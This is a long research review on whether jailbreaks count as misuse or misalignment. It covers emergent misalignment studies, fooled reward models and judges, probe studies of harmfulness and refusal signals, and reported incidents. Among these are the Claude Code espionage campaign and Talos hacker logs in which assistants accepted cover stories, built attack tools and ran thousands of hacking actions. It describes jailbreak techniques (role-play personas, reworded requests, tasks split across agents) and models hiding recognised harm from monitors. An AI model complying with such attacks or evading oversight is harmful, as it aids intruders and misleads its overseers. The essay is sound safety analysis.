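Some researchers doubt that the insecure-code model is deeply misaligned. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports that a copy of the model, when asked the question about ruling the world, proposed kindness and empathy centres. The copy wrote more like a person than a chatbot, and the replicators suggested that fine-tuning had broken the constraints OpenAI had added to the original text predictor. The original team replied that the replicators had not compared their copy with the control models, which had also become less coherent but not misaligned. The replicators agreed that this comparison was worth making.

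Giordani (2025) defends a similar idea with more evidence in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. He compared three versions of an open model: the original text predictor, the version trained as an assistant, and the assistant fine-tuned on insecure code. The fine-tuned version gave harmful sentences about the same probability as the original predictor did, while the assistant gave them a much lower probability. Giordani also found a direction in the model's internal activity that responds both to insecure code and to harmful answers in general, and concluded that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment instead of creating new malice.

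If one internal mechanism supports all of a model's good conduct, damage to it should weaken refusal along with everything else. This is hard to reconcile with a model that still refuses most harmful requests. Giordani's data are also evidence against the idea that training simply erodes one mechanism. He compared the updates that training would make on insecure code when the user had asked for it and when the user had not. The two sets of updates often pointed in different or opposite directions. The model is sensitive to whether the user asked for the code, which again suggests that more than one mechanism supports its good conduct.

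Later work has confirmed that emergent misalignment exists but has made the insecure-code result look fragile. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) found that training on insecure code misaligned a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen model but not the general version of the same size. Training on bad medical, sporting and financial advice produced models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work, and were far more coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of two OpenAI models and two much larger Qwen models on the eight questions featured by Betley and colleagues.

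The broadest test so far is from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after, leaving out questions from the subject of the training. If *r* is the share of answers that show a behaviour, their score for the change is

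(*r* after − *r* before) / (1 − *r* before),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model became as bad as it could be. On average across the eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although it did raise discrimination by 0.18 on this scale. A team that relied on those questions alone would have missed the change.

Their results support a partial separation, because the traits separated clearly in one model but rose together in another. Averaged over the 13 datasets, no model's refusal rate moved by more than about six percentage points, and for three of the eight it went up slightly. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.425 for deception but only 0.032 for dangerous content and zero for help with weapons of mass destruction. The deception figure makes the change look larger than it is, because the models were already deceptive on about half or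 more of these questions. From a starting point of 50%, it would mean a rise to about 71%. In Ministral 3 14B, deception and dangerous content both rose by 0.64, though Domingues and colleagues warn that some of this model's decline may be lost ability.

Research on personas suggests that jailbreaks that change a model's persona may draw on some of the same internal features as emergent misalignment, even if other jailbreaks do not. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the misaligned models. Some of their misaligned reasoning models mentioned DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak, in their chains of thought. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment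 training in four open-weight models strengthened features linked to jailbreak personas and deception, and weakened those linked to the assistant's identity.

Compliance also takes different forms. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports that models altered to comply with harmful requests did so at nearly the same rate, but that the rest of their behaviour changed by widely different amounts and some could still identify the harm.

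### What partial separation means for teams

Filing jailbreaks under misalignment would make an alignment team responsible for them, but the team's existing tests might not detect the problem. A model like Betley's jailbroken one could do fairly well on tests of deception and power-seeking and still help anyone who asked for a weapon. A safeguards team that looked only at refusals could approve a model that declines harmful requests but quietly sabotages its users' code. Whichever team handles jailbreaks, somebody has to test the same model for both compliance with harmful requests and behavior such as deception and sabotage.

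Repairs need the same care. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless training examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. That is encouraging, but after success on their questions, a safeguards team would still need to test whether the model had become any harder to jailbreak. An alignment team likewise couldn't conclude from better refusal that a model had stopped deceiving people. Because the traits also overlap in some models, one team's change to training could affect the other's results, so the developer would want to rerun both sets of tests after each change.

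The alignment team would also need some of the skills of people who write jailbreaks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined a fix for emergent misalignment: telling the model during training that it is a malicious assistant. The model then behaved much better on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when the instructions at the start of a conversation mentioned insecure code, even without asking for anything malicious. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model. Testers have to search for the input that triggers a fault like this, as red teams already do when they look for jailbreaks.

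## The case for treating robustness as one shared problem

Searching for jailbreaks overlaps with searching for hidden triggers. On one view, this overlap means that robustness to hostile inputs shouldn't be classed as solely a misuse problem or solely a misalignment problem, because it is a technical property that a developer needs whether the threat is a malicious user or a misaligned model.

### AI overseers that can be fooled

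FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, set out an early version of the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay begins by noting that most methods for aligning a model use a helper system to train or check it. A common helper is the reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they would prefer. It then scores the main model's answers faster and more cheaply than people could, and training pushes the main model towards whatever scores well.

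If the reward model has a blind spot, the main model can score well by exploiting it instead of doing what people wanted. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the attacker may be just the training algorithm, which adjusts the main model in whatever direction raises the score. According to the essay, reward models of the time gave high scores to some gibberish, so developers had to penalise the main model for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

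A fooled reward model therefore resembles a jailbroken chatbot. In both cases, a search finds an input that makes a trained system respond in a way its developer would reject. A person searches for the input that jailbreaks a chatbot, while the input that fools a reward model comes from the model it oversees.

How much this matters depends on whether the main model has the ability and the incentive to fool its helper. FAR.AI rated the risk as high for methods that reward a model for satisfying an AI overseer, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. It rated the risk lower for training a model to copy human demonstrations, which gives the model little incentive to fool anyone but limits it to roughly human performance. It also rated tools that only inspect a finished model as fairly low risk. But if a model fails inspection, a company that has spent heavily on it will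 probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard it, which gives the model several chances to pass.

The essay's best evidence that greater capability may not make overseers harder to fool comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, they produced an opponent that beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. Letting KataGo look further ahead helped, but a later attack still won 76% of games when the program searched 10 million positions, thousands of times more than it needs to outplay people. The essay accepts that the result may not carry over to reward models. Still, the researchers had picked Go because they expected it to be a hard case, since Go programs are built to resist an opponent.

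In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of someone solving the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of a solution only afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever solves it. It was therefore more excited about alignment methods that still work when some of the systems overseeing the main model are fooled. A developer could keep the main model away from the tools that inspect it, or run several independent checks so that one deception does not fool them all. It could also periodically return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the improved overseer, which would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick twice. The independent checks closely resemble the varied monitors Greenblatt proposed for catching bioterrorists, although Greenblatt was worried about users and FAR.AI mainly about models.

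The essay supports treating robustness as a shared problem more than it supports assigning it to a shared team. Its main concern is that a powerful model will fool the systems meant to align it. An aligned model that outsiders can trick "would not necessarily pose a danger", although the essay does raise concerns about governments tricking very capable systems. Someone could accept all of this and still leave everyday jailbreaks to a safeguards team.

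### The same training loop in two chapters

Shah and colleagues describe the same adversarial training loop in section 5.3.2, on misuse, and section 6.3.5, on misalignment. The developer finds failures, retrains the model on them and searches again. Both sections also cite latent adversarial training, a variant that looks for harmful disturbances to the model's internal activity instead of harmful wordings.

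The two sections cover different inputs. For misuse, testers look for things a user might send, such as a role-play, a request buried inside another task, or a doctored image. For misalignment, they look for situations that are rare in ordinary training and in which the model might act badly without anyone asking it to. One example is a situation with strong evidence that testing has ended and real use has begun.

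A tester cannot construct some of the situations in which a model might misbehave. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can work out those factors, but the model could easily check them if they appeared. With latent adversarial training, a tester might still be able to produce the internal state the model would be in if it believed it had seen them, and train it not to misbehave in that state. This gives alignment researchers a reason to use the technique that people defending against ordinary users may not have. The search for such states should exclude any in which the model believes its developer *wants* the harmful act, because those don't test whether the model would defy its developer.

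The adversary also differs between the two sections. In section 5.3.2 it is the user, and the developer is trying to protect the model from manipulation. In section 6.3.5 it may be the model itself, and the developer is trying to protect the judge, a cheaper AI that scores the model's behaviour during training. The judge plays the same role as FAR.AI's vulnerable helper. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that adversarial training worked better on larger language-model classifiers, but that attackers could still beat them easily.

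Misuse and misalignment differ most in what counts as success. For misuse, success means that attackers cannot get seriously dangerous help, and Shah and colleagues want a red team to assess this for the model and its safeguards together. For misalignment, a fall in bad behaviour is ambiguous, because the model may have improved or may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge does not notice. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the result with methods not used in the training, such as examining the model's internal activity.

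A milder version of this can also mislead safeguards teams. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a 2017 experiment in which adversarial training taught image classifiers to withstand the usual attacks, but they still failed on misleading images taken from an attack on another model. The training had made the classifiers' weaknesses harder to find with the usual attacks, though the classifiers were not hiding them. Independent checks help with both problems, but only the alignment team also has to consider that the model may be *trying* to pass.

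### How security specialists classify jailbreaks

Computer security has long classified attacks without considering whether the system under attack has good values. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes the same approach to AI. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The March 2025 edition was still current in November 2026.

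The guide lists four broad goals for attacks on systems that generate text or images. An attacker may want to stop other people using the system, make it serve the attacker's ends instead of its intended ones, or steal private information. The fourth goal, which the guide adds specifically for generative AI, is "misuse enablement", meaning getting around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. Jailbreaks fall mainly under this goal. They are a form of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and needs only the ability to send it messages. Someone who controls the model's weights can pursue the same goal by retraining the model until it stops refusing, but the guide classes this as a different attack because it requires much more access.

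This only partly supports the misuse label, because "misuse" in this scheme names an attacker's goal, and the same technique can serve other goals. In a prompt injection, for example, a third party may use a jailbreak to override the application designer's instructions to the model, perhaps so that it recommends a fraudulent product to the user. Vassilev and colleagues classify that as an attack on the system's integrity. Their classification lists some techniques several times for this reason.

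The guide can't settle the argument about misalignment either, because it leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Its entry called "misaligned outputs" refers to outputs that an attacker has manipulated to serve their own purposes. Sorting by the attacker's aim and access is reasonable for a security guide, whose readers need to know how attackers get in, but it leaves no category for cases where a model knowingly complies with a harmful request.

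Security research supports the shared view more strongly on limits and remedies. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Tramèr that detecting a misleading input is equivalent to classifying it robustly, which is very hard. So a developer cannot count on avoiding the problem by adding a separate detector. Detectors still help in practice, as Anthropic's classifiers have shown, but they may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard.

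The guide recommends building systems on the assumption that a model *will* produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. A model with access to sensitive data may leak it, so the designer limits what the model can see and do. In their chapter on misalignment, Shah and colleagues similarly suggest confining a model to a sealed environment and giving it only the permissions it needs. They point out that these measures also apply when outsiders hijack a model that is not misaligned, for instance with a jailbreak.

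The shared view is most convincing here, because limits on a model's permissions block an action without anyone knowing why the model attempted it. These limits help less with the scam message, because the text itself is harmful and the model needs no special permissions to write it.

### When alignment work makes misuse easier

Treating the two problems together would be less attractive if progress on one made the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that some alignment methods probably increase the risk of misuse. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work, but they think a milder version of the conflict may exist today. A misaligned AGI might seize power for its own ends, while an aligned one would do what the people controlling it wanted, which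 might include helping them seize power. A would-be dictator can't do much with a system that ignores instructions, so work that makes an AI more reliable also makes it more useful for carrying out a long and complicated crime.

They concentrate on two families of methods. One is learning from feedback, which includes training on human ratings and constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI model supplies the ratings. This training makes a model more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but jailbreaks get around it. Anyone able to retrain the model can also use the same method to reward harmful answers instead of harmless ones.

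The other family is representation engineering, in which a developer inserts patterns into a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest or less inclined to seek power. Inserting the opposite patterns makes it less honest or more inclined to seek power. Different people could misuse this method, because it requires access to the model's internals. Anyone has that access if the company publishes the weights. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, the threat comes from its staff, a government that coerces them, or a thief who has stolen the weights.

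Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the conflict is inevitable. In principle, an AI that served the interests of everyone it could affect would avoid it, because there would be no one left to turn it against. They doubt this would offer much protection in practice, because someone with enough access could use the same methods to retrain the AI to serve a narrower group. Partial alignment might also help if it were enough to prevent a takeover but not enough for a person to carry out a long plan with the system's help. Unfortunately, a partially aligned AI could also be obedient enough to do terrible damage for someone, yet not aligned enough to prevent a takeover. They are more hopeful about measures outside the model, such as slowing competition between developers or requiring independent risk assessments, which should reduce both dangers.

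They also single out robustness as a likely exception. Feedback training and representation engineering give people new ways to steer a model, whereas robustness work tries to keep the model's existing behaviour stable when someone tries to disrupt it. They see no similarly direct path from that work to catastrophic misuse. The argument is speculative, as they acknowledge, and covers only a few techniques. But it gives the shared view some unexpected support, since even a developer with reservations about some alignment research can want more work on jailbreaks.

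They mention in a footnote that the exception has a drawback, since nobody can redirect a perfectly robust system if its goals were wrong to begin with. Belrose and Pope made a similar point when they called jailbreaks a form of control. Developers want a model that resists manipulation by strangers but accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that even this willingness to accept correction, called corrigibility, lets whoever is in charge redirect the AI to new purposes.

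Before engineers can train a model to resist improper influence, somebody has to decide which influence is proper, so robustness isn't quite the neutral technical property that treating it as one shared problem requires. That decision is easy when the request is to build a weapon, and one team could serve both purposes without much argument. It is harder when whoever is trying to change the model's behaviour has a plausible claim to authority, such as a business customer or a government. A safeguards team and an alignment team might then ask for different behaviour from the same model.

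### Whether a fix for jailbreaks carries over

If robustness is one property, a model that has learned to resist jailbreaks should also behave better in alignment tests with no attacker present, such as tests for deception or sabotage. If jailbreaks and misalignment share only training methods, better refusals might leave those results unchanged or even make them worse.

To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers could train several copies of a model against jailbreaks, give other copies the same amount of unrelated training, and run the same alignment audit on both groups before and after. The second group is a control, needed because almost any further training can shift a model's behaviour a little. The audit would also need some tests that look nothing like the training examples, or the model might pass by recognising the format.

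Research on emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can affect a model's behaviour more broadly, but it can't replace this experiment because it mostly involves training models to behave worse. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how models describe their own inner states, summarises earlier work in which making 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. This makes it plausible that training against jailbreaks also affects more than refusals. But a small amount of bad training may have broader effects than a small amount of good training, and the finding doesn't show whether a model would become more or less honest after learning to refuse more firmly.

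Domingues and colleagues found that refusal and deception are partly separate, which is one reason not to count on a general improvement. Another is that making a system more robust can have side effects, a familiar problem in robustness research. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a "robustness tax" on image classifiers. One of the best-defended systems of 2022 identified ordinary images with 84% accuracy, a level that undefended systems had reached four years earlier. Vassilev and colleagues report that AI systems built for robustness can also become less fair, and they recommend measuring such properties together whenever someone proposes a new defence. Their examples come mostly from systems that classify or predict, so they don't establish how large any such side effects would be in a chatbot. A chatbot might start refusing harmless requests, which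 developers already watch for. It might also become less candid about why it refused, which a jailbreak test would not reveal.

A company could therefore have good reasons to pool its attack tools and red teams but keep separate measures of success. For example, the next round of training against jailbreaks could include any triggers that the alignment auditors found.

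## Does a jailbroken model know it is doing harm?

A jailbreak is both misuse and misalignment under Google DeepMind's definition only if the model knowingly causes the harm. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* assumes that jailbroken models know they are doing harm, but some readers think many of them are tricked. Researchers can partly test whether a model knows by examining its internal activity and written reasoning. So far, the answer depends a lot on the kind of jailbreak.

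### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" in section 4.2 of their paper. They call a model's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic* reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system itself or in the process that trained it. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's internal activity, even if the model cannot put it into words.

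*Extrinsic* reasons lie in the outside world. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, and nothing in the model or its training explains why it hurts this time. Harm of this kind is a mistake, unless the user wanted it.

This is much looser than the everyday idea of knowledge. Shah and colleagues say that in a human it would include unconscious biases. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that rejects loan applicants from minority groups because some part of it adjusts the evaluation by group. Another is a trading system that is rewarded for making money and penalized only when caught insider trading. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, but it would still be misaligned.

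The fraud example easily passes this test because the model named the fraud in its chain of thought. It would pass even without the chain of thought if a probe could detect the fraud in the model's activations. So the case is misalignment as well as misuse.

The request told the model what the message was for, whereas nobody told the joking AI that its user was at a funeral. Someone could still object that the message does no harm until the user sends it, which happens outside the model, like the funeral. This objection is stronger if the user falsely says the message is for a fraud-awareness class and nothing in the conversation suggests otherwise. The harm then depends on a lie the model cannot detect, which is an extrinsic reason, so the case is misuse alone.

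Many jailbreaks therefore meet both definitions, and on a strict reading most of them might. Shah and colleagues count goal misgeneralisation as a source of misalignment. If refusal training never covered a certain disguise, a model may answer a harmful request in that disguise without recognising it. The fault is in the model and its training, so a strict reader could call this misalignment too. Developers can't use such a broad definition to work out what went wrong. It helps them to know whether the model measurably recognised the harm.

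### Recognition, deception and disguise

A model may recognise the harm and comply anyway, as in the fraud example. Teaching it more about fraud would not help much, because it already has the information. The developer needs to train it to refuse when it recognises harm. An alignment team, or whoever runs the refusal training, is best placed to do this.

In other cases the user deceives the model about the context. Searching a company's network for weaknesses is routine work for a consultant with a contract and a crime for almost anyone else, but both may type the same request, and the model can't check with the company. Training can make a model less likely to believe absurd stories, but it can't enable the model to tell whether a plausible one is true. The useful fixes are therefore mostly outside the conversation, where a safeguards team can check who the user is, ask for proof of permission,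 and compare what an account does over several weeks with what its owner claims.

Sometimes the model does not recognise that a request is harmful, for instance when the attacker has hidden it in a programming task. The developer can include more disguised requests in adversarial training, or have a separate classifier read the answer, where the harm may be easier to see. Judging by what such teams generally do, the staff who train the model would handle the first fix and a safeguards team the second, and both would rely on red teams to find the disguises.

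*A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, a short forum post, draws a related distinction between "cognition attacks" and "generalization attacks". Cognition attacks exploit quirks in how a model processes text, and the post predicts that filtering or rewording the input would stop many of them. Generalization attacks exploit situations where training left it unclear what the model should do, such as when a user asks for help building a bomb because someone has threatened to kill them otherwise. Rewording that request would achieve little because the model already understands it, but more training examples should help.

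The bomb example also shows that a model can recognise danger without recognising that its developer wants it to refuse. A model must recognise both to comply knowingly, and most of the experiments test only whether it recognises harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new request's position along it roughly measures how harmful the model represents the request to be. Researchers can also add the direction to the numbers as the model runs, which they call steering, to see whether its behaviour changes.

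Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Earlier research had found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal, and people often assumed that it measured harmfulness too. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the request. At the end of the request, harmful requests tended to cluster together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests that it would accept were close to harmless ones.

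Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the reasons differed, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, so that a model that judged the request harmful would have to answer yes rather than refuse. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore makes a model refuse without changing its judgment of whether the request is harmful.

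Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some of them. The harmfulness signal also changed little when Zhao and colleagues retrained a model to accept harmful requests. A detector that used Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to spot unsafe text. So in many of these cases, Qwen2 complied with a request that its internal activity marked as harmful.

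Other jailbreaks suppress the recognition of harm, at least for a while. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Prompts that gave the model a lawless character to play suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal on. Requests that another AI had reworded until they got through suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. When the attacker hid the request in a coding task, both signals were low and the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

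Chua and colleagues then looked at the first 32 tokens of each answer. The harmfulness signal returned for the role-play and reworded requests, roughly as it appears in other harmful answers, but too late to change the model's response. It returned only moderately for the coding attacks. A rewording can therefore hide the harm from a model while it reads the request, and the model may detect the harm after it starts answering but continue anyway. In such a case, the model at first fails to recognize the harm, but its later compliance is closer to knowing.

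They used these findings to design a training method, also called HARC, that makes the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together as the model reads and writes. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. General ability hardly changed, and neither model became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. But the training has no effect on a signal that is absent, so on Llama it cut the success rate of reworded requests from 47% to 6% but that of coding attacks only from 35% to 29%.

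This contrast is good evidence that the cause of a jailbreak affects which repair will work. The contrast was weaker in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where the same training cut the success of coding attacks from 69% to 24%. Perhaps a larger model recognises more disguised requests, though that is a guess. If a model is open, someone with access to its weights can also undo the defence with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues leave open what to do when a model is "genuinely deceived" and treats both the request and its own answer as harmless.

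Their measure of harmfulness may be flawed because the harmful requests came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, made up of ordinary chat. The direction between them could partly reflect topic or style. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, reduced this problem by writing a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and grammatical form. They tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with four role-play scenarios. The models refused 41% to 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set, and 0% to 10% under role-play.

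Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role-play. If **r** is the average difference without role-play and **d** is the average difference with it, their score is essentially

(**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**),

which is 1 if the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 if nothing is left along it. They concentrated on requests that the models had refused until the role-play was added. In the later layers of three models, on one of the two test sets, the score at the request itself was 0.75 to 0.80. At the point where the answer was about to begin, it was only 0.09 to 0.14. When a model refused despite the role-play, this later score was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models still registered most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests as they read, but much less of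 it was left when they began to answer.

They also edited the activity at that later point. Restoring what the role-play had removed brought refusal back, in every case at the best settings, but they built and tested this correction on the same requests. Similar edits reduced harmful compliance on requests held back for testing, but one of them raised refusals of *harmless* requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Google's Gemma. The edits show that this activity influences refusal, but they are far too imprecise to use as a defence.

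The three studies suggest that jailbroken models register the harm in some cases but not all. They are weaker evidence about any particular conversation, partly because Chowdhury and colleagues' scores are averages over groups of requests. Their study also had no independent check of the harmless counterparts. In three of its four models, the role-play prompts lacked a standard opening instruction that the plain prompts had, though the fourth, Gemma, had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern. All three studies used open models because this work requires access to a model's internals, and most of those models were small by 2026 standards.

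A probe can also find information that a model contains but doesn't use. In Chua and colleagues' study, the "refusal" signal was active on reworded requests even in models that did not refuse them. This hardly matters for Shah and colleagues' test, because they ask only whether a probe *could* predict the harm. People who mean more than that by "know" will want evidence that the signal guides what the model does. The steering experiments provide some, since changing the harmfulness signal changes both how the model judges a request and how readily it answers.

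### Models that argue themselves into compliance

Written reasoning looks like more direct evidence because it can state the harm explicitly. Yong and Bach found that it did so in most cases where models reasoned their way into complying with a harmful request. They also followed each of 313 harmful prompts with a question about whether it was unsafe, meaning that it violated ethical guidelines or could cause harm. The models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. Without that question, models of this kind gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the prompts, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from.

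Mentioning ethical guidelines brings this test closer to checking whether the model knows that its developer would object. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes a similar check, in which models altered to comply with harmful requests had to audit a request instead of answering it. Outsiders can run such checks on commercial models because the checks don't require access to the models' internals. However, the question directs the model's attention to harm, so a model that recognizes harm when asked may not have been considering it when it complied.

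Yong and Bach studied what happens between a model's recognition of harm and its answer. Using directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness, they tracked a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, sentence by sentence through 102 examples. Sentences containing an excuse, such as that the user was probably a researcher, lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 points on their scale and raised compliance by 3.1. When they had the model regenerate those sentences until the excuse was gone, neither measure changed much. Raising perceived harmfulness again after an excuse led to more refusals.

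So the model may recognise the harm at the start of its reasoning and register it less by the end. It has made up its own innocent explanation for the request, although nobody lied to it. In Shah and colleagues' terms this is still misalignment, for the same reason as the trader that comes to believe in its own honesty. An identity check on the user would not have prevented it, so it needs a different fix from ordinary deception. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* gives examples of second thoughts that could interrupt such reasoning, including that a model can't just assume good intentions and that a disclaimer doesn't absolve it.

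No one was attacking these models. For actual jailbreaks, Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-doing*, a 2026 study of role-play by Qin and colleagues in which models also complied after acknowledging the risk in their reasoning. Even in Yong and Bach's experiments, excuses explain only some of the failures, since they appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading. s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards compliance at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Some of its excuses may therefore have justified what it was already likely to do, although the regenerated sentences show that the excuses also had an effect of their own. Excuses also don't always lead to harm. Yong and Bach trained a safer version of the model, and about 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained excuses. Someone who read only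 the reasoning in those cases could easily have expected the model to comply.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If developers use a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, which Shah and colleagues advise against, the model might leave the word "fraud" out of its reasoning while recognising the fraud just as well. Reasoning that mentions the harm is therefore decent evidence that the model knows about it, especially if a probe agrees, but a model that doesn't mention the harm may still know.

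### Deception in real attacks

The best-known case of a deceived model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

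If Claude believed the cover story, the reasons for the harm were largely extrinsic, because the operators' identity and authorization were facts about the outside world. Anthropic's response fits that reading, since detecting the activity, banning the accounts and notifying the victims are safeguards work. But the story explains Claude's later actions less well than its decision to start. By Anthropic's account, Claude went on to harvest passwords, extract private data and sort it by its value as intelligence. A security tester might need to show that data could be stolen, but would have little reason to sort it by its value to a spy agency. Only measurements of Claude's internal activity could show whether it registered the difference between this work and a security test.

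*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), a study by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, provides more varied evidence. It examined prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers mostly used closed models, which developers run on their own servers and can surround with safeguards. Talos found that most of the time a user just claimed to have permission, to own the equipment or to be taking part in a hacking competition, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

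This seems to support the view that jailbroken models are deceived. It also suggests that a developer could prevent a lot of misuse by verifying such claims, which a model cannot do from inside a chat. Some models asked for proof. One told a user that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal, and requested a written agreement or a link to a programme that pays people to find bugs. But users could sometimes get past the objection by repeating that the work was for such a programme. Another operator's assistant refused to run an exploit without written permission, but in other conversations it accepted the user's word that they owned the site.

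Several of the logs are harder to explain as simple deception, because the model had evidence against the cover story. One operator wanted to send millions of people notices about accounts that many of them had never opened. The assistant objected that people on one of the lists had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The assistant reversed its verdict based on that claim alone and declared that "the ethical question evaporates". The names of the datasets pointed to other companies, but the assistant explained them away with a story that the operator had not offered.

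This closely resembles the behaviour Yong and Bach found in small models, except that a real user was pressing for it. The operator's claim was a lie, but the conversation contained evidence against it, and the assistant had just been reasoning about that evidence. Under Shah and colleagues' test, the harm would therefore probably count as intrinsic. In another case, a user told an assistant that the work was for a hacking competition, but the targets included platforms carrying live surveillance cameras. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions.

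A claim of permission can also become less convincing as evidence against it builds up. One user said he was testing his home network's defences against floods of traffic, and the assistant built the tool he wanted. It objected repeatedly once he began to mention large numbers of Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which he seemed to control, but by then he had a working version. The assistant was deceived at first and recognised the problem later, so its better judgement helped but came too late to be enough on its own.

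The clearest case in the logs of models failing to recognise harm was a hacking system called Hephaestus. Its operators divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and described the tasks in neutral words. No agent had the whole plan, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any of them refused. Training each agent to act on the harm it recognises would not have helped much, because each task on its own revealed so little of the attack. To detect the attack, someone would have had to connect the tasks, which is again a job for a safeguards team.

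Talos did not sample these cases at random. They come from people careless enough to expose their logs, so they can't be used to estimate how often models refuse such users or how common each kind of failure is. A reader can also tell from a transcript that a model accepted a claim, but not whether it believed it. A developer could investigate this by replaying conversations from its own records with probes attached to the model, and by asking the model separately whether it finds the user's story credible.

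## How the label affects what is tested

Probes could help a developer find out whether a model recognised the harm in a real conversation, but jailbreak testers are not usually trying to learn that. Misuse testers measure how much effort an attacker needs to get dangerous help, while alignment testers study what a model tends to do, often with no determined attacker involved. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a developer that runs only the tests associated with its preferred label could overlook a serious problem.

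### Testing the model or the whole service

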